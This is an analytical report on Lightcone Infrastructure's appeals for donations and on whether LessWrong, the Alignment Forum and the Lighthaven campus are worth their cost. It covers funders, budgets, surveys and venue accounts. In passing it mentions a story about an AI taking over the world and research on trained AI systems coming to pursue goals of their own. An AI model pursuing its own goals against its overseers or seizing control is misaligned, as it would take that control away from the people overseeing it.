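# Lightcone Infrastructure's case for funding LessWrong and Lighthaven

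## What does Lightcone run, and why did it ask the public for money?

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It provides websites, a conference venue and grantmaking software to people trying to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its main concern is the risk from advanced AI. Oliver Habryka leads a core staff of about six.

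Lightcone has three main projects. The oldest is LessWrong, a discussion site founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Alongside it, Lightcone runs the Alignment Forum, a site for research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The second project is Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in a former hotel, which Lightcone rents out for conferences, fellowships and retreats. The third is the S-Process, software that helps a group of evaluators divide a donor's money among applicants. Habryka also considers Lightcone responsible for the health of the rationality community, the social and intellectual network that grew up around LessWrong and its early writers.

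In November 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure asked the public for $3 million in a post by Habryka, *(The) Lightcone Is Nothing Without Its People*. He wrote that there was "no organization that has been more cost-effective at reducing AI existential risk" over the previous five years, and that this would probably hold for the next five. He said he was not highly confident in the claim, but that the evidence seemed on balance to support it.

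The claim compares Lightcone's effect per dollar with that of every other group in the field. It could be false even if LessWrong and Lighthaven do a great deal of good, because another group might do more with the same money. It also depends on whether Lightcone's effect is good or bad. Habryka himself thinks the wider social cluster around Lightcone has done roughly as much harm as good, and that it is unclear whether the overall effect is positive. He credits Lightcone with reducing the harm.

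### From a neglected forum to a hotel

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012. By 2016 activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak, according to Lightcone's funding page on Manifund, a site where charitable projects seek donors. In 2017 Habryka decided to rewrite the software from scratch. He launched "LessWrong 2.0" late that year and opened the Alignment Forum in 2018. His team worked within the Center for Applied Rationality, another Berkeley nonprofit, before moving to its own charity. The main forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with a given amount of money, has also used LessWrong's software since 2019.

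Lightcone began running physical spaces after LessWrong's users said in interviews that finding collaborators and getting good feedback were bigger obstacles than any a new website feature could remove. It started with a shared office in Berkeley, then bought the hotel for $16.5 million and spent roughly $6 million renovating it. Money for such projects was plentiful at the time. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, never paid for Lighthaven directly, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka did not plan for the campus to break even.

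### How the funders fell away

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sued to recover money. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, around half of what the Future Fund had given it, and spent another 15% of the original sum on legal fees. This implies that the fund had given about $3.4 million, of which Lightcone kept about $1.2 million.

The settlement also reduced what Lightcone could expect from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking programme in which rotating "recommenders" evaluate applicants. Its main financier is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation advanced the $1.7 million against future giving. In return, Tallinn pays only half of whatever SFF recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million.

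Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) had been another large supporter. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists a $3 million general-support grant from October 2023. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which later stopped funding rationality community building. Habryka says the exclusion applies even when such work is a small part of what an organisation does. He attributes the withdrawal to reputational harm to Moskovitz.

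That left the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where Lightcone's friendships with recommenders are an obstacle. Recommenders must recuse themselves when they have close ties to an applicant, and Habryka estimates that about half have had to do so for Lightcone. Some of the recommenders SFF has named have ties to Lightcone. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the blogger Scott Alexander, who had given Lightcone $100,000 the year before. Nate Soares of MIRI was a recommender in 2025, and Lightcone built the website for his book on AI risk.

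Habryka roughly estimates that one sixth of the old funding remains. He assumes the three funders gave equal amounts. Two have stopped giving, and half of SFF's share goes towards the advance. Lightcone had already cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million during 2023. Donations from individuals kept it running that year, including $1 million each from the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb.

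SFF's recommendations for Lightcone have since grown, from $513,500 in 2024 to $1,311,000 in 2025. The 2025 sum is the fifth largest listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Of that, $500,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. The announcement also lists about $1.2 million more that goes to Lightcone on behalf of other projects, such as John Wentworth's research, for which Lightcone provides only the legal and accounting structure.

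### Did they leave for reasons unrelated to impact?

Habryka bases the main argument for giving on this history. Large funders normally take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for other donors. But if the funders who knew Lightcone still rate it highly and cannot fund it for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness", an outside donor has a rare chance to fund something excellent that large funders have had to pass up.

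FTX fits the argument well, since a donor's bankruptcy is no evidence against its grantees. Good Ventures is a harder case, because a foundation that funds much of the AI safety field has to consider whether a grant to one group damages the others. If officials or scientists take AI risk less seriously because they associate it with the rationality community, that harms the cause Lightcone serves, and a full estimate of Lightcone's cost-effectiveness would have to subtract the harm. If the damage falls only on Moskovitz personally or on causes unrelated to AI, it doesn't change Lightcone's effect on AI risk, and a programmer who gives $1,000 does not share the problem. The reasons Habryka reports are compatible with either possibility, so calling them reputational doesn't show that they are irrelevant to impact.

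Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, commented under the 2024 appeal. Rose thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety and were likely to remain so at least into the medium term, and that readers who share Lightcone's approach could reasonably count it among their best donation options. But Rose said Good Ventures had withdrawn before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue its support and at what level, and was not sure what it would have decided. This supports a weaker premise than Habryka's: Open Philanthropy's staff did not turn Lightcone down on the merits, but they did not approve another grant either. Rose also thought the returns to extra money probably diminish faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, so it is unclear how much more donations would add.

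SFF's continued support is evidence that it thinks highly of Lightcone, though that support is not wholly independent. Lightcone helped build the S-Process, which SFF uses to allocate money, and Tallinn is also the lender behind Lighthaven's mortgage. The strict rule on recusals, however, makes SFF's support stronger evidence.

Some of the barriers to funding were lower than they had seemed in 2024. Habryka had said that Lightcone never applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, because he helped manage a sister fund. That fund gave Lightcone a grant in 2025, but he expects its new leadership to avoid making another.

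### Where the $3 million would go

Asked in the comments for a breakdown, Habryka posted this budget for the coming year:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Core staff (six people) | $1.40M |
| Lighthaven upkeep | $1.60M |
| Lighthaven mortgage interest | $1.00M |
| LessWrong hosting and software subscriptions | $0.12M |
| Dedicated software and accounting staff | $0.33M |
| **Total costs** | **$4.45M** |
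| Expected Lighthaven income | –$2.55M |
| **Shortfall** | **$1.90M** |

Lightcone had also postponed a $1 million interest payment due in November 2024 until March 2025. Adding that payment to the shortfall gives $2.9 million, which Habryka rounded up to set the $3 million goal.

Several donors disliked having to fund all of Lightcone's projects together. Joel Burget, who valued the website, gave $500 and wrote that he would have given more if he hadn't thought most of the money was going to Lighthaven. One researcher called LessWrong a clear success but doubted that more features would improve it, and preferred to see the venue grow. Another commenter, Czynski, wanted Lightcone to split into separate organisations so that he could recommend Lighthaven alone.

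Habryka replied that Burget had it backwards, and the table supports Habryka on ordinary running costs. Lighthaven's upkeep and interest come to $2.6 million and its expected income is $2.55 million, so it accounts for only $50,000 of the $1.9 million shortfall. The rest comes from the cost of the core staff, the software and the accounts.

Burget's worry is still partly justified, because the postponed $1 million interest payment was a Lighthaven cost and the core staff do not work only on the website. Habryka guessed that they would spend about 65% of their time on LessWrong. A Lightcone employee who posts as kave assigned the other 35%, worth $490,000, to Lighthaven and added the late interest, for a total of just under half of the $3 million. In a year without a late payment, the same method puts Lighthaven's share at less than 30%. Burget doubled his donation after reading the two replies.

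The impression may have come from an earlier budget on Lightcone's Manifund page. There, Lightcone assigned $0.9 million of a $2.7 million request to Lighthaven, assuming the campus would earn only $1.6 million.

Separate accounts would not protect LessWrong from Lighthaven's financial risks. As kave conceded, Lighthaven has large costs that Lightcone cannot easily avoid, and one bad year there could endanger LessWrong too. A donor who earmarks a gift for the website still faces that risk.

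### The argument over salaries

An anonymous commenter objected to the $1.4 million listed for core staff. The commenter divided it by six, got about $230,000 per person, and suggested that people whose organisation was close to failure should take half. Elizabeth, a writer on the site with close ties to the team, pointed out that the figure includes payroll taxes, health insurance and other costs of employment, so take-home pay is lower.

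Habryka replied that the cut had already happened. Salaries had averaged half their normal level for six to eight months, he had given up his own entirely, and he had donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. His pay had averaged around $70,000 over his years there. He did not think Lightcone could sustain the reduced salaries, and he expected to lose staff if they continued.

By December 2025, Habryka described the normal policy as paying roughly 70% of what each person could confidently earn in industry, though actual pay had drifted below that because Lightcone had not raised salaries for some time. Half of 70% is about a third of the market rate, which matches his 2024 remark that he would end up encouraging people to earn three times as much elsewhere. Employees make a real sacrifice under this policy, but it also ties the charity's costs to software engineers' salaries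 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Whether donors get good value depends on how hard these employees would be to replace. Habryka's case relies heavily on their being hard to replace, since he hires about one generalist a year and moves them between web development, construction and events.

### What the appeals raised

The first appeal closed in January 2025 at about $2.1 million, some $900,000 short of its goal. Further money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in the middle of the year covered the postponed interest, so Lightcone did not have to borrow against a building it owns next to the campus. In 2025 Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations covered the gap almost exactly. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and the other projects. The rest, about 45% of the year's donations, went to Lighthaven, with $1 million paying the interest postponed from 2024 and $400,000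 covering an operating gap because the campus did not break even as forecast.

When Habryka made his second appeal, in December 2025, Lightcone had less than a month of spending in the bank. If it raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to shut Lightcone down, sell Lighthaven and find another home for LessWrong's content. With $2 million, Lightcone could continue its existing work, take on at least one new major project and make one or two hires. He aimed to raise $3 million. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million, and would have added 25% without the repayment to Tallinn. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) reports a gift of $100,000 and gives respect for Habryka's thinking and judgement as the main reason.

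By June 2026, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation platform Every.org, showed $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million. That amount is just above the shutdown threshold. Lightcone raised at least that much, since the page leaves out wire transfers, gifts of shares and donations through European partners. Lightcone's donation profile still listed the fundraiser in late August.

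Lightcone's finances could improve in two ways. If Tallinn applied the halving rule in full to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2024 and 2025 recommendations, he withheld about $912,000, and a further recommendation of about $760,000 would clear the debt. SFF scheduled the results of its 2026 main round for September, with a budget of $10 million to $20 million for the largest track.

The other possible source, donations from employees of the AI company Anthropic, is far larger. Many early employees have promised stock to charity, and the company adds to their gifts. In December 2025 Habryka estimated about a 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026. He would not have been surprised if employees were trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $20 billion a year by the end of 2027, though he expected them to succeed in giving away only about half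 of that. A commenter asked whether it would be a pity to let Lightcone close just before this money arrived.

In mid-2026, *Funding Anthropalypse*, a newsletter excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a "coming" windfall from Anthropic and OpenAI of more than $37 billion that could be available the following year. Even when the money arrives, Lightcone may be an awkward recipient. Habryka describes its stance towards the AI companies as relatively adversarial. He thinks this makes Lightcone a poor fit for distributing all of their employees' donations, though he considers it otherwise well prepared for the job.

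## Would AI safety research be worse off without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum?

Lightcone Infrastructure is seeking $2 million in its 2026 fundraiser, most of which would go into developing LessWrong and related projects. The case for giving therefore depends heavily on what AI safety research would lose without the site. That loss may be smaller now than in 2017, when there were few other places to discuss the subject.

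### How many people use the site?

In the 2024 appeal, Habryka reported that activity on LessWrong had grown four- to fivefold since 2017 on almost every measure, to about twice the old site's peak. Users had added about 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments. Many measures peaked in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and two widely read pieces by Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI. Habryka treats these figures as a sanity check and doesn't claim that the new writing exists only because of Lightcone.

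Most visitors hardly read the site. Habryka put the yearly total at about 3 million users and 12 million minutes of reading, or four minutes per person. Far fewer people use the site regularly. One donor read the appeal's graphs as showing 4,000 users a month, excluded half as students and casual visitors, and calculated that the forum cost $1,000 a year for each of the rest. Habryka replied that the graphs showed weekly numbers averaged over each month. About 230,000 people visited the site each month, and about 10,000 of them used it while logged in. Using the logged-in total lowers the donor's figure to $400.

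The 2025 appeal reported almost twice as many users as in earlier years and about 65% more sessions and page views. But Habryka added in a footnote that AI agents, which browse the web for their users, had distorted the count, and that the increase was probably overstated by a factor of two. Halving it leaves about 50% more users and 33% more sessions. The appeal still recommends multiplying the 2024 estimates of LessWrong's value by roughly 1.5, which fits the corrected number of users but not the corrected amount of use. The totals in the two appeals suggest an even smaller rise, from about 20 million page views a year to 22 million by early December 2025. At that pace, the full year would reach 24 million, up 20% before any correction for AI agents.

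The multiplier also makes little difference to the estimates. Habryka calculated that adverts on LessWrong would earn about $40,000 a year, while buying the same number of visits through adverts would cost up to $40 million. These prices differ by a factor of up to a thousand, so a change of 20% or 50% would be almost no help to a donor. His other main estimates come from surveys of researchers in 2020 and 2023, which visitors who arrived in 2025 can't affect.

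### Would the research have appeared elsewhere?

Habryka says that in 2017 a newcomer could barely learn AI alignment from public writing, or needed more than 200 hours. The field depended on conversations with a few researchers, mostly at MIRI or around Paul Christiano, who was then developing a rival approach. By 2020, Habryka says, many people could get started by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best posts. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that year that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

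The appeal includes researchers' praise for 14 posts. Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, said Alex Zhu's 2018 guide to Christiano's ideas was a major reason he came to work on them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said *Embedded Agency*, a series by two MIRI researchers, was the first writing on alignment he had read that raised the right questions. In the comments, a donor described watching David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of AI models, introduce students to the subject with a LessWrong post on the "logit lens", a way to see a language model's top prediction for the next word partway through its computation.

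These reports are good evidence that the posts were useful, but weaker evidence that the posts depended on LessWrong. Habryka argues that most of the high-quality alignment research on the site appears nowhere else, and that the "vast majority" would not have been published without the Alignment Forum. His main example is Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, which Christiano published only on the Alignment Forum although he had a blog. But he could have published it on his blog, so the example shows which audience he preferred. Some of the other work Habryka lists also exists elsewhere. For example, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which explains how a trained AI system could come to pursue goals of its own, is also a research paper.

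Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave more direct support in 2021, when he wrote that LessWrong had made him more comfortable polishing and posting dialogues that had previously been private or on a little-used site. Habryka's argument is also stronger as a case that the site helps discussion than as a case that it helps publication. He says Zhu might have studied Christiano's ideas just as closely without the site, but Yudkowsky would not have read the result and other researchers would not have seen Yudkowsky's response.

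Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures, tried academic publishing, the main alternative to LessWrong, when he was a philosophy student. He found that papers on AI safety took ten times as long to write and then years to publish, while LessWrong gave him quick replies. He and his wife donated $10,000 in 2024, but he expected the site's role to shrink because there were now many other places to discuss advanced AI. His account suggests that LessWrong will have less effect in the future than it had in the past.

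### What two surveys of researchers found

Open Philanthropy tried to measure such influences more systematically. It invited people who, in its view, were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, and asked what had brought them into the field or made them more effective. About 200 people answered in 2020. Open Philanthropy weighted their answers by how much impact it expected each person's work to have, and compared the results with what each organisation had spent:

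| Organisation | Cost per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for gifted school students | $9 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

LessWrong did nearly twice as well per dollar as 80,000 Hours. SPARC did far better than both, though it relies mostly on volunteers and the table's costs exclude their time. The list is incomplete, partly because Open Philanthropy favoured organisations whose budgets were easy to find.

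About 350 people answered the 2023 survey, which asked them to pick the four most important influences from a long list. Open Philanthropy shared the number of mentions but no cost-effectiveness estimates, so Habryka divided the mentions by his own rough figures for spending between 2020 and early 2023. He used slightly different periods for different organisations. His result for 80,000 Hours implies 3.25 years of spending and his result for Lightcone implies 3.5. The last column below uses 3.25 years throughout:

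| Project | Mentions | Yearly spending | Mentions per $1M, Habryka | Mentions per $1M, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The correction helps Lightcone, but its lead over 80,000 Hours would disappear if it had spent 15% more than Habryka estimated.

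The ranking also depends on which mentions are credited to LessWrong. Of Lightcone's 55 mentions, 15 were for its other work. Without them, the score falls to 5.4, below both 80,000 Hours and the university groups. This understates LessWrong's score if the other work also used much of the money. LessWrong alone would still score higher than 80,000 Hours if it accounted for less than about 83% of Lightcone's spending. The survey also counted Yudkowsky's writing separately, with 45 mentions. Adding those raises the score to 13.4, about twice that of 80,000 Hours. Lightcone hosts many of his essays, but he wrote the best-known ones years before Habryka's team took over, and some respondents may have named both him and the site.

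Habryka calls the exercise an "abuse of numbers". He concludes that Lightcone is competitive with the best options by this narrow method, but that the case for it being the very best is unstable. The recalculation supports both conclusions.

Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy thought the method behind these estimates broadly made sense, though the results were rough. Cost-effectiveness figures can mislead when few people have encountered a programme, but Rose thought enough had encountered LessWrong that this wasn't a serious worry. As evidence outside the surveys, Rose said that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are the main public place for detailed discussion of AI safety research plans, and that mainstream news articles increasingly link to them. Rose felt no personal debt to the site, so this judgement is more useful than one from a grateful user.

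Rose's main reservation was that the surveys largely miss harm. Open Philanthropy did ask about negative effects, but most of the people it invited had been helped into the field by something. Someone whom LessWrong put off AI safety would probably not have been invited. Rose also thought a reasonable person could accept that important discussions happen on LessWrong and still believe they would go better on another platform.

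### Did LessWrong take its writers from blogs?

Czynski, the commenter who wanted to fund Lighthaven alone, made the strongest version of this objection. If people post on LessWrong instead of keeping their own blogs, the site's growth adds little to the total. It could even do harm, since Czynski thinks a strong independent blog is more visible and influential than a LessWrong post, and less prone to groupthink. Czynski said comment sections on several rationalist blogs had declined after the relaunch, and that no great alternatives remained because LessWrong had "killed them".

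Elizabeth said the comments on her blog had almost disappeared and the interesting discussion now took place on LessWrong and Twitter. Another commenter checked how active the blog's comments had been before LessWrong's relaunch. In the first three months of 2017, her 13 posts drew 62 comments, 36 of them on one post about the US election, and half of the other posts drew none.

The commenter then looked at Zvi Mowshowitz, a popular blogger who also publishes his posts on LessWrong. The comparison used his posts from early 2017 and a series on corporate life from 2020:

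| | Early 2017 | 2020 series |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 3 months | 2 months |
| Posts | 21 | 17 |
| Comments on his blog | 284 | 259 |
| Median comments per post on his blog | 5 | 16 |
| Comments on LessWrong | not counted | 349 |

Mowshowitz's blog received slightly more comments per post than before, and LessWrong more than doubled the total discussion of the 2020 series. The commenter concluded that the two sites probably help each other.

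This is good evidence against the claim that LessWrong always draws comments away from other blogs. But Mowshowitz's readership may have grown between 2017 and 2020, which would hide any comments he lost to LessWrong. The comparison also covers a writer who kept his blog, whereas Czynski worried about people who gave theirs up or never started one. And the number of comments doesn't show whether their quality fell, as Czynski complained it did.

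One such writer, long-standing LessWrong user Vaniver, replied that they never started a blog for essays, partly because LessWrong was available. But Vaniver also found the site's ready-made audience a strong motivation to write, so some of the essays might not exist without LessWrong.

If LessWrong closed, some of its users would regroup elsewhere. One donor in 2025 expected the community to survive in diminished form, perhaps on the newsletter platform Substack. Another suggested planning a good AI safety forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund. A well-run replacement would make Lightcone much less important, but the new forum's founders would need to attract the same researchers and persuade them to keep answering one another.

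### What would more money add?

Even if LessWrong has been excellent value on average, additional funding for it may not be. On its Manifund page, Lightcone Infrastructure presents its past record as the best predictor of its future work. But users write most of the content for free, so we can't infer from that record what a larger budget would add. Rose guessed that returns diminish "something like 3x-10x" faster there than at many other grantees, but called the number very made-up.

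Even a milder decline could change the ranking. LessWrong would lose its lead in the 2020 survey if its next dollar did only about half as much as its average dollar, assuming the next dollar at 80,000 Hours did as much as the average dollar there.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view. He donated $3,000 because he had benefited from the site and wanted to pay his fair share. But he thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid deep cuts would probably do less good than some other donations.

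Habryka answered in 2024 that Lightcone was nowhere near that point. He said it was heading for bankruptcy, so donors should consider the value of having a LessWrong team at all. He also said that spending could not shrink gradually, because dismissing all the specialist programmers and a third of the core staff would save at most about 20%. This is a good reply while closure is likely, but it is weaker for donors in mid-2026, when the known donations had just passed the level below which Habryka expected to shut down. Further money would help Lightcone avoid borrowing, keep its current pace and start new projects, so the value of that money depends more on those projects.

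The researcher who doubted that more features would improve LessWrong found its pages increasingly busy and didn't want AI writing tools or tutors. Habryka replied that without steady development the site would probably die within three or four years, as the first LessWrong had. The original site's owners kept the servers running and fixed bugs, but largely missed the shift to mobile phones. He expected AI chatbots to bring the next shift, and guessed with little confidence that 15–20% of LessWrong's new users already came from them.

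The researcher became significantly more optimistic after this reply. But the first LessWrong is a single case, and it had also lost much of its best writing. Yudkowsky had finished his main series of essays there and Scott Alexander had started his own blog, so more programming work might not have kept the readers.

Habryka's best example of a successful feature is "quick takes", short informal posts that LessWrong began to display more prominently in 2023. He said they soon accounted for close to 40% of his favourite content on the site. The benefits of other projects are less certain. Rewriting much of the site's code in 2025 took about eight months of staff time, and his staff disagreed about whether to do it. A two-month trial of AI tools in late 2024 produced only a few useful applications, though he wants to try again with better models.

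Another donor, who gave $5,000, thought LessWrong's main problem was a lack of good posts, which better design would do little to fix. The donor said they could choose what to read from the titles. Habryka answered that most traffic goes to posts more than a year old, and that readers need help finding these among roughly 100,000 posts.

The need for moderation is easier to establish. Submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and many broke the site's rules on AI-generated writing. Lightcone built software to detect such text and a new interface that cut the time moderators spend by about 40%. If that reduction applies to each submission, moderating three times as many would still take 80% more time. Without moderation, researchers would have to search through many AI-written posts to find one another's.

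This weakens the suggestion that LessWrong could run almost unattended, but it doesn't show that the site needs its present budget. Mikhail Samin, who advises against donating to Lightcone, argues that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends. Hosting and software subscriptions came to only $120,000 in the 2024 budget, so the disagreement is about how many staff the site needs. Habryka has said he would not want to run the site on a much smaller budget in the long term.

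A donor must also compare LessWrong with other work they could fund. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to give, thought Lightcone had high expected value and could use more money well, but he preferred to fund policy work. He illustrated his reasoning with invented numbers. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone improves every kind by 20%, a donation to Lightcone is worth two points. That is more than he gave an average AI safety organisation but less than the five points he gave well-directed policy work.

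On these numbers, Lightcone would have to improve the whole field by 50% to match the policy work. If good policy work is one of the ten kinds and benefits as much as the others, the figure falls to about 36%. Either would be a large improvement for even an important website to make. But the result depends on Dickens's belief that good policy work is worth five times the average. A donor who thinks it is worth less than twice the average should prefer Lightcone. The example also gives each donation to Lightcone credit for the whole 20%, and a donor who accepts Rose's view of diminishing returns would have to use a smaller number.

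## Is Lighthaven worth what it costs?

Unlike LessWrong, Lighthaven has paying customers, whose fees covered almost 90% of its costs in 2025. Donors had to cover the rest. Whether the campus is worth donors' money depends on how much its clients gain beyond what they pay, and on whether the meetings there lead to better work on AI risk.

### How a building is supposed to help research

Habryka designed the campus to address the shortage of collaborators and good feedback that LessWrong's users had described. He thinks ordinary conference centres do this badly. Their guests mostly talk standing up in hallways, where a conversation can grow to 20 people or more. Lighthaven has many indoor and outdoor nooks for conversations of two to six people. A nook becomes uncomfortable with about eight people, so bigger groups break up. Habryka took many of these ideas from the architect Christopher Alexander,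 who wrote about the design of communal spaces.

He also kept tables scarce on purpose, according to a discussion under *Lighthaven DC*, a June 2026 proposal for a similar venue in Washington. Someone who puts a plate down on a table finds it awkward to get up again, and so stays in a conversation that isn't going well. A visitor who had attended a conference at Lighthaven disagreed, saying the fire pits were harder to leave than the tables. The visitor also missed having somewhere to put shared work.

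The second part of the theory is about getting visitors to stay. Habryka wants weekend visitors to return as fellows for several weeks, then for several months, and finally as researchers who remain for years. He compares the visitors to a river and the people who stay to the sediment that forms its shore. He guesses that a new reader usually needs three or four years of meeting people in person before becoming an active contributor to LessWrong.

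Lighthaven's permanent group is still small. In 2024 Habryka named six people whom the campus supported long-term. He put the whole group, including Lightcone's staff, at 10 to 20, compared with more than 100 at the shared office that Lighthaven replaced. He wants it to grow very slowly.

His best example of the process is a story written at a retreat hosted by Lightcone. After other guests said they found it hard to picture a sudden AI takeover, the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a widely read story about an AI disaster. Gwern published it in March 2022, eight months before Lightcone bought the hotel, so it is evidence for retreats in general but only weak evidence for the value of owning a venue.

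### Who owns the campus?

Lightcone owns Lighthaven through a subsidiary, which *Lighthaven DC* identifies as Lighthaven LLC. Jaan Tallinn is the lender. Older records contain other names because Lightcone was still part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) when it bought the hotel in November 2022. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* said CFAR owned Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, the company that held the property. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR, Lightcone and Lightcone Rose Garden as separate defendants.

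The loan came from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company. The LessWrong question *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* pointed to the company's name in the county's records of the purchase. The FTX estate said in its complaint that Tallinn owns Slimrock and that Slimrock lent $20 million, with $16.5 million for the purchase and $3.5 million for renovation. Habryka has also called the loan a mortgage from Tallinn.

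Habryka wrote that a company owned by Tallinn held "100% of the equity in Lighthaven", which seems to contradict this. People had asked whether FTX's lawsuit endangered the campus, and he probably meant that Tallinn's loan was as large as the property's value, leaving nothing for other creditors to take.

FTX's part in the purchase remains disputed. Habryka denies that FTX paid for Lighthaven directly, but Protos reported that the FTX estate alleged FTX had paid a $1 million deposit on the hotel as a loan and was never repaid.

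Lightcone owes 5% interest on Tallinn's loan, or $1 million a year, and repays none of the principal. These are good terms, since *Lighthaven DC* assumes that a philanthropist lending for a new venue would now charge 8%. At that rate, Lightcone would owe $1.6 million a year.

The debt also means that closing the campus would probably free no money for LessWrong. In 2024 Habryka valued the property at about $20 million as a conference venue, but he thought most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and pay about $15 million. At either price, repaying Tallinn's loan would use up all the proceeds.

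### What it earns and what it costs

Habryka has given two figures for the cost of the renovation, about $6 million and $7–8 million. They largely agree, because the higher one includes $1.2 million for the building next door. Tallinn's loan paid for about $3.5 million of the total, and most of the remaining $3 million came from SFF and Open Philanthropy.

The yearly accounts have improved, though less than Habryka forecast:

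| | 2024 | 2025, forecast | 2025, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Revenue | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| **Result** | **–$0.8M** | **$0** | **–$0.4M** |

Revenue in 2025 was $600,000 above forecast, but running costs were $1 million above forecast. Habryka had expected costs to stay flat because he saw many inefficiencies to remove. About $300,000 of the costs was property tax, which Lightcone will get back if the authorities approve its application for an exemption. The refund would reduce the 2025 loss to about $100,000.

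*Lighthaven DC* gives a smaller gap of $150,000, based on an operating profit of about $850,000 before interest. Leaving out the property tax would explain most of the difference. On its 2026 fundraising page, Lightcone Infrastructure put the previous year's support for the campus at around $500,000.

*Lighthaven DC* reports a 2026 revenue forecast of $3.5 million, which its author expected to cover the interest in full. If running costs stay at the $2.6 million in Habryka's accounts, Lighthaven would still fall $100,000 short of covering it. The forecast was also uncertain, since in June the campus had few bookings for the autumn.

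Lighthaven has also lost its largest known client. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's revenue. It then decided to move its summer programme to its own space. Habryka expects the campus to earn more without MATS in the long run, because almost every other client pays more per day, but he didn't expect to complete the change within 2026.

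His accounts partly support this. MATS paid about $240,000 a month. If nobody else used the campus during its stay, other clients paid about $285,000 a month over the rest of the year. Five more months at that rate would bring in $1.4 million.

Those clients are hard to find. Conference organisers mostly want weekends, and Lighthaven had few left to sell. One of Lightcone's staff counted 11 unbooked weekends in a year, but that included Christmas and a September programme that earned some money. The same person expected growth to come mainly from higher prices and new clients willing to pay them. A fellowship that fills the bedrooms on weekdays for months is harder to replace than a weekend conference. Habryka's theory also depends on such programmes to turn visitors into residents.

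### Do clients gain more than donors pay?

A venue that loses money can still deserve support if its clients gain more than it loses. Habryka estimates this gain from the way Lightcone negotiates prices with organisations it knows. Lightcone asks the client for the highest price it would pay before preferring its next-best option. It then estimates how much hosting the event would add to its own costs and charges the midpoint between the two figures. On average, clients' maximum was about twice the added cost.

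If the added cost is *c*, the client values the event at 2*c* and pays 1.5*c*. The value is therefore 1.33 times the revenue (2 ÷ 1.5). At that ratio, Lighthaven's 2025 event revenue of about $3.1 million implies a value of about $4.1 million, against total costs of $3.6 million.

The result is sensitive to the first number:

| Most a client would pay | Price charged | Value ÷ revenue | Value in 2025 | Value minus costs |
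|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*c* | 1.5*c* | 1.33 | $4.1M | +$0.5M |
| 1.5*c* | 1.25*c* | 1.20 | $3.7M | +$0.1M |
| 1.25*c* | 1.125*c* | 1.11 | $3.4M | –$0.2M |

The campus stops being worth its costs when clients' maximum falls below about 1.4*c*. However, the last row is hard to reconcile with the accounts, because it would mean that events added almost $2.8 million to Lightcone's costs, more than the $2.6 million it cost to run the whole campus for the year.

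A more serious problem is that the $3.6 million appears to leave out the time of Lightcone's core staff. In the 2024 discussion, kave assigned $490,000 of their pay to Lighthaven. Adding that brings the cost to $4.09 million, so even with Habryka's ratio, Lighthaven only just breaks even against the $4.13 million in value.

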